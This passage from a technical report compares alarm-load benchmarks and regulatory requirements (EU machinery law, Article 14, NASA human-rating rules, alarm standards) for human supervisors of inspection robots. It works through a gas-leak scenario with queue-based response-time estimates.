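The standards also give benchmarks for the load on one operator, calculated from at least 30 days of data:

| Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average rate, probably acceptable | About 6 an hour, or 150 a day |
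| Average rate, most an operator can manage | About 12 an hour, or 300 a day |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than about 1% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | About 1% to 5% |

A flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 in ten minutes. The 1% target still allows about seven hours of flood a month. A control room could have an evening like Waymo's in San Francisco and meet that target, although it would exceed the limit of 10 alarms in any ten minutes.

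The average rates do not transfer well to robots, because the number of reports an operator can handle depends on how long each one takes. CoSTAR's operator handled 52 reports in the one-hour Prize Round, more than four times the "manageable" rate, probably because each took only seconds to review. If each report took ten minutes to investigate, even 6 an hour would take up all of the operator's time.

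A low report rate can also hide a poor detector. If the robot in the earlier example took a month to do its 10,000 inspections, its 210 reports would average 7 a day. That is far below the limit, but 95% of them would still be false alarms. For robots, utilisation and the share of real reports are better measures of everyday load. The flood limit is more useful because it detects a surge from a shared cause, whatever the monthly average is.

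### A possible gas leak and a busy supervisor

Suppose an inspection robot in a chemical plant gets a high gas reading beside a pipe joint while its supervisor is busy with another robot. The reading could come from a leak or a faulty sensor. When this section discusses NASA's rules, the joint is inside a crewed spacecraft instead.

| Text | What it requires | What it leaves to the designer |
|---|---|---|
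| Machinery Regulation | An alert if the situation needs the supervisor, and a robot that keeps itself safe meanwhile | What the robot does until someone answers |
| Article 14, where it applies | A supervisor who can understand the report, reject it and stop the robot | Whether anything acts before the supervisor looks |
| NASA's human-rating rules | Detection and a warning to the crew, and a way to isolate or recover from a leak that could be catastrophic, without help from Earth | Which steps software takes and which the crew takes |
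| Alarm standards | A priority, a written response and a time limit | The time limit itself, and what to automate |

EU machinery law does not make clear whether the leak itself must trigger an alert. The regulation mostly concerns dangers from the machine, and the leak is a danger from the plant. But the robot could ignite the gas, and separate EU rules cover equipment for explosive atmospheres. The designer also has to decide whether it is safer for the robot to stop at once, which could leave a hot motor in the gas, or to drive away, which keeps the motors running longer.

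*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a drone for inspecting underground mines, where the worst outcome was a fire or an explosion. The developers focused on having the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. They based this response on an analysis of hazards in mines, which a general law can't provide.

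Response time is the largest gap. Suppose the gas becomes dangerous eight minutes after the report. The supervisor takes two minutes per report on average, with the same variation as in the earlier queue model, and 27 other reports arrive each hour.

| How the supervisor receives the report | Chance that dealing with it takes more than 8 minutes |
|---|---|
| It joins the back of the queue | 74% |
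| It comes next, after the current report | 9% |
| It interrupts the current report | 2% |

Neither EU law explicitly rules out the first arrangement, and NASA's requirements set no general response time. The alarm standards come closest to ruling it out, because they would require the designer to write down the eight-minute limit, and comparing that limit with the queue would show that the arrangement was inadequate. Even an interruption fails about one time in 50, so if the consequences are severe enough, software should close the valve when nobody has answered after a few minutes.

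None of the four texts sets a maximum number of robots per person. A designer could estimate one from the alarm benchmarks. If each robot raises one alarm every four hours, 24 robots would produce 6 an hour, which is probably acceptable. But if a gas cloud drifted across the site and triggered alarms on 12 robots within ten minutes, the supervisor would face an alarm flood. The safe number therefore also depends on how many robots one event can affect and whether the software merges their alarms.

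Once a designer has chosen such limits, software can check them while the robots work. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse where a monitoring program checked the distance between an overhead robot and a person against limits derived from robot safety standards. A control room could similarly track how long its oldest gas alarm has gone unanswered and call a second supervisor before the eight minutes run out.
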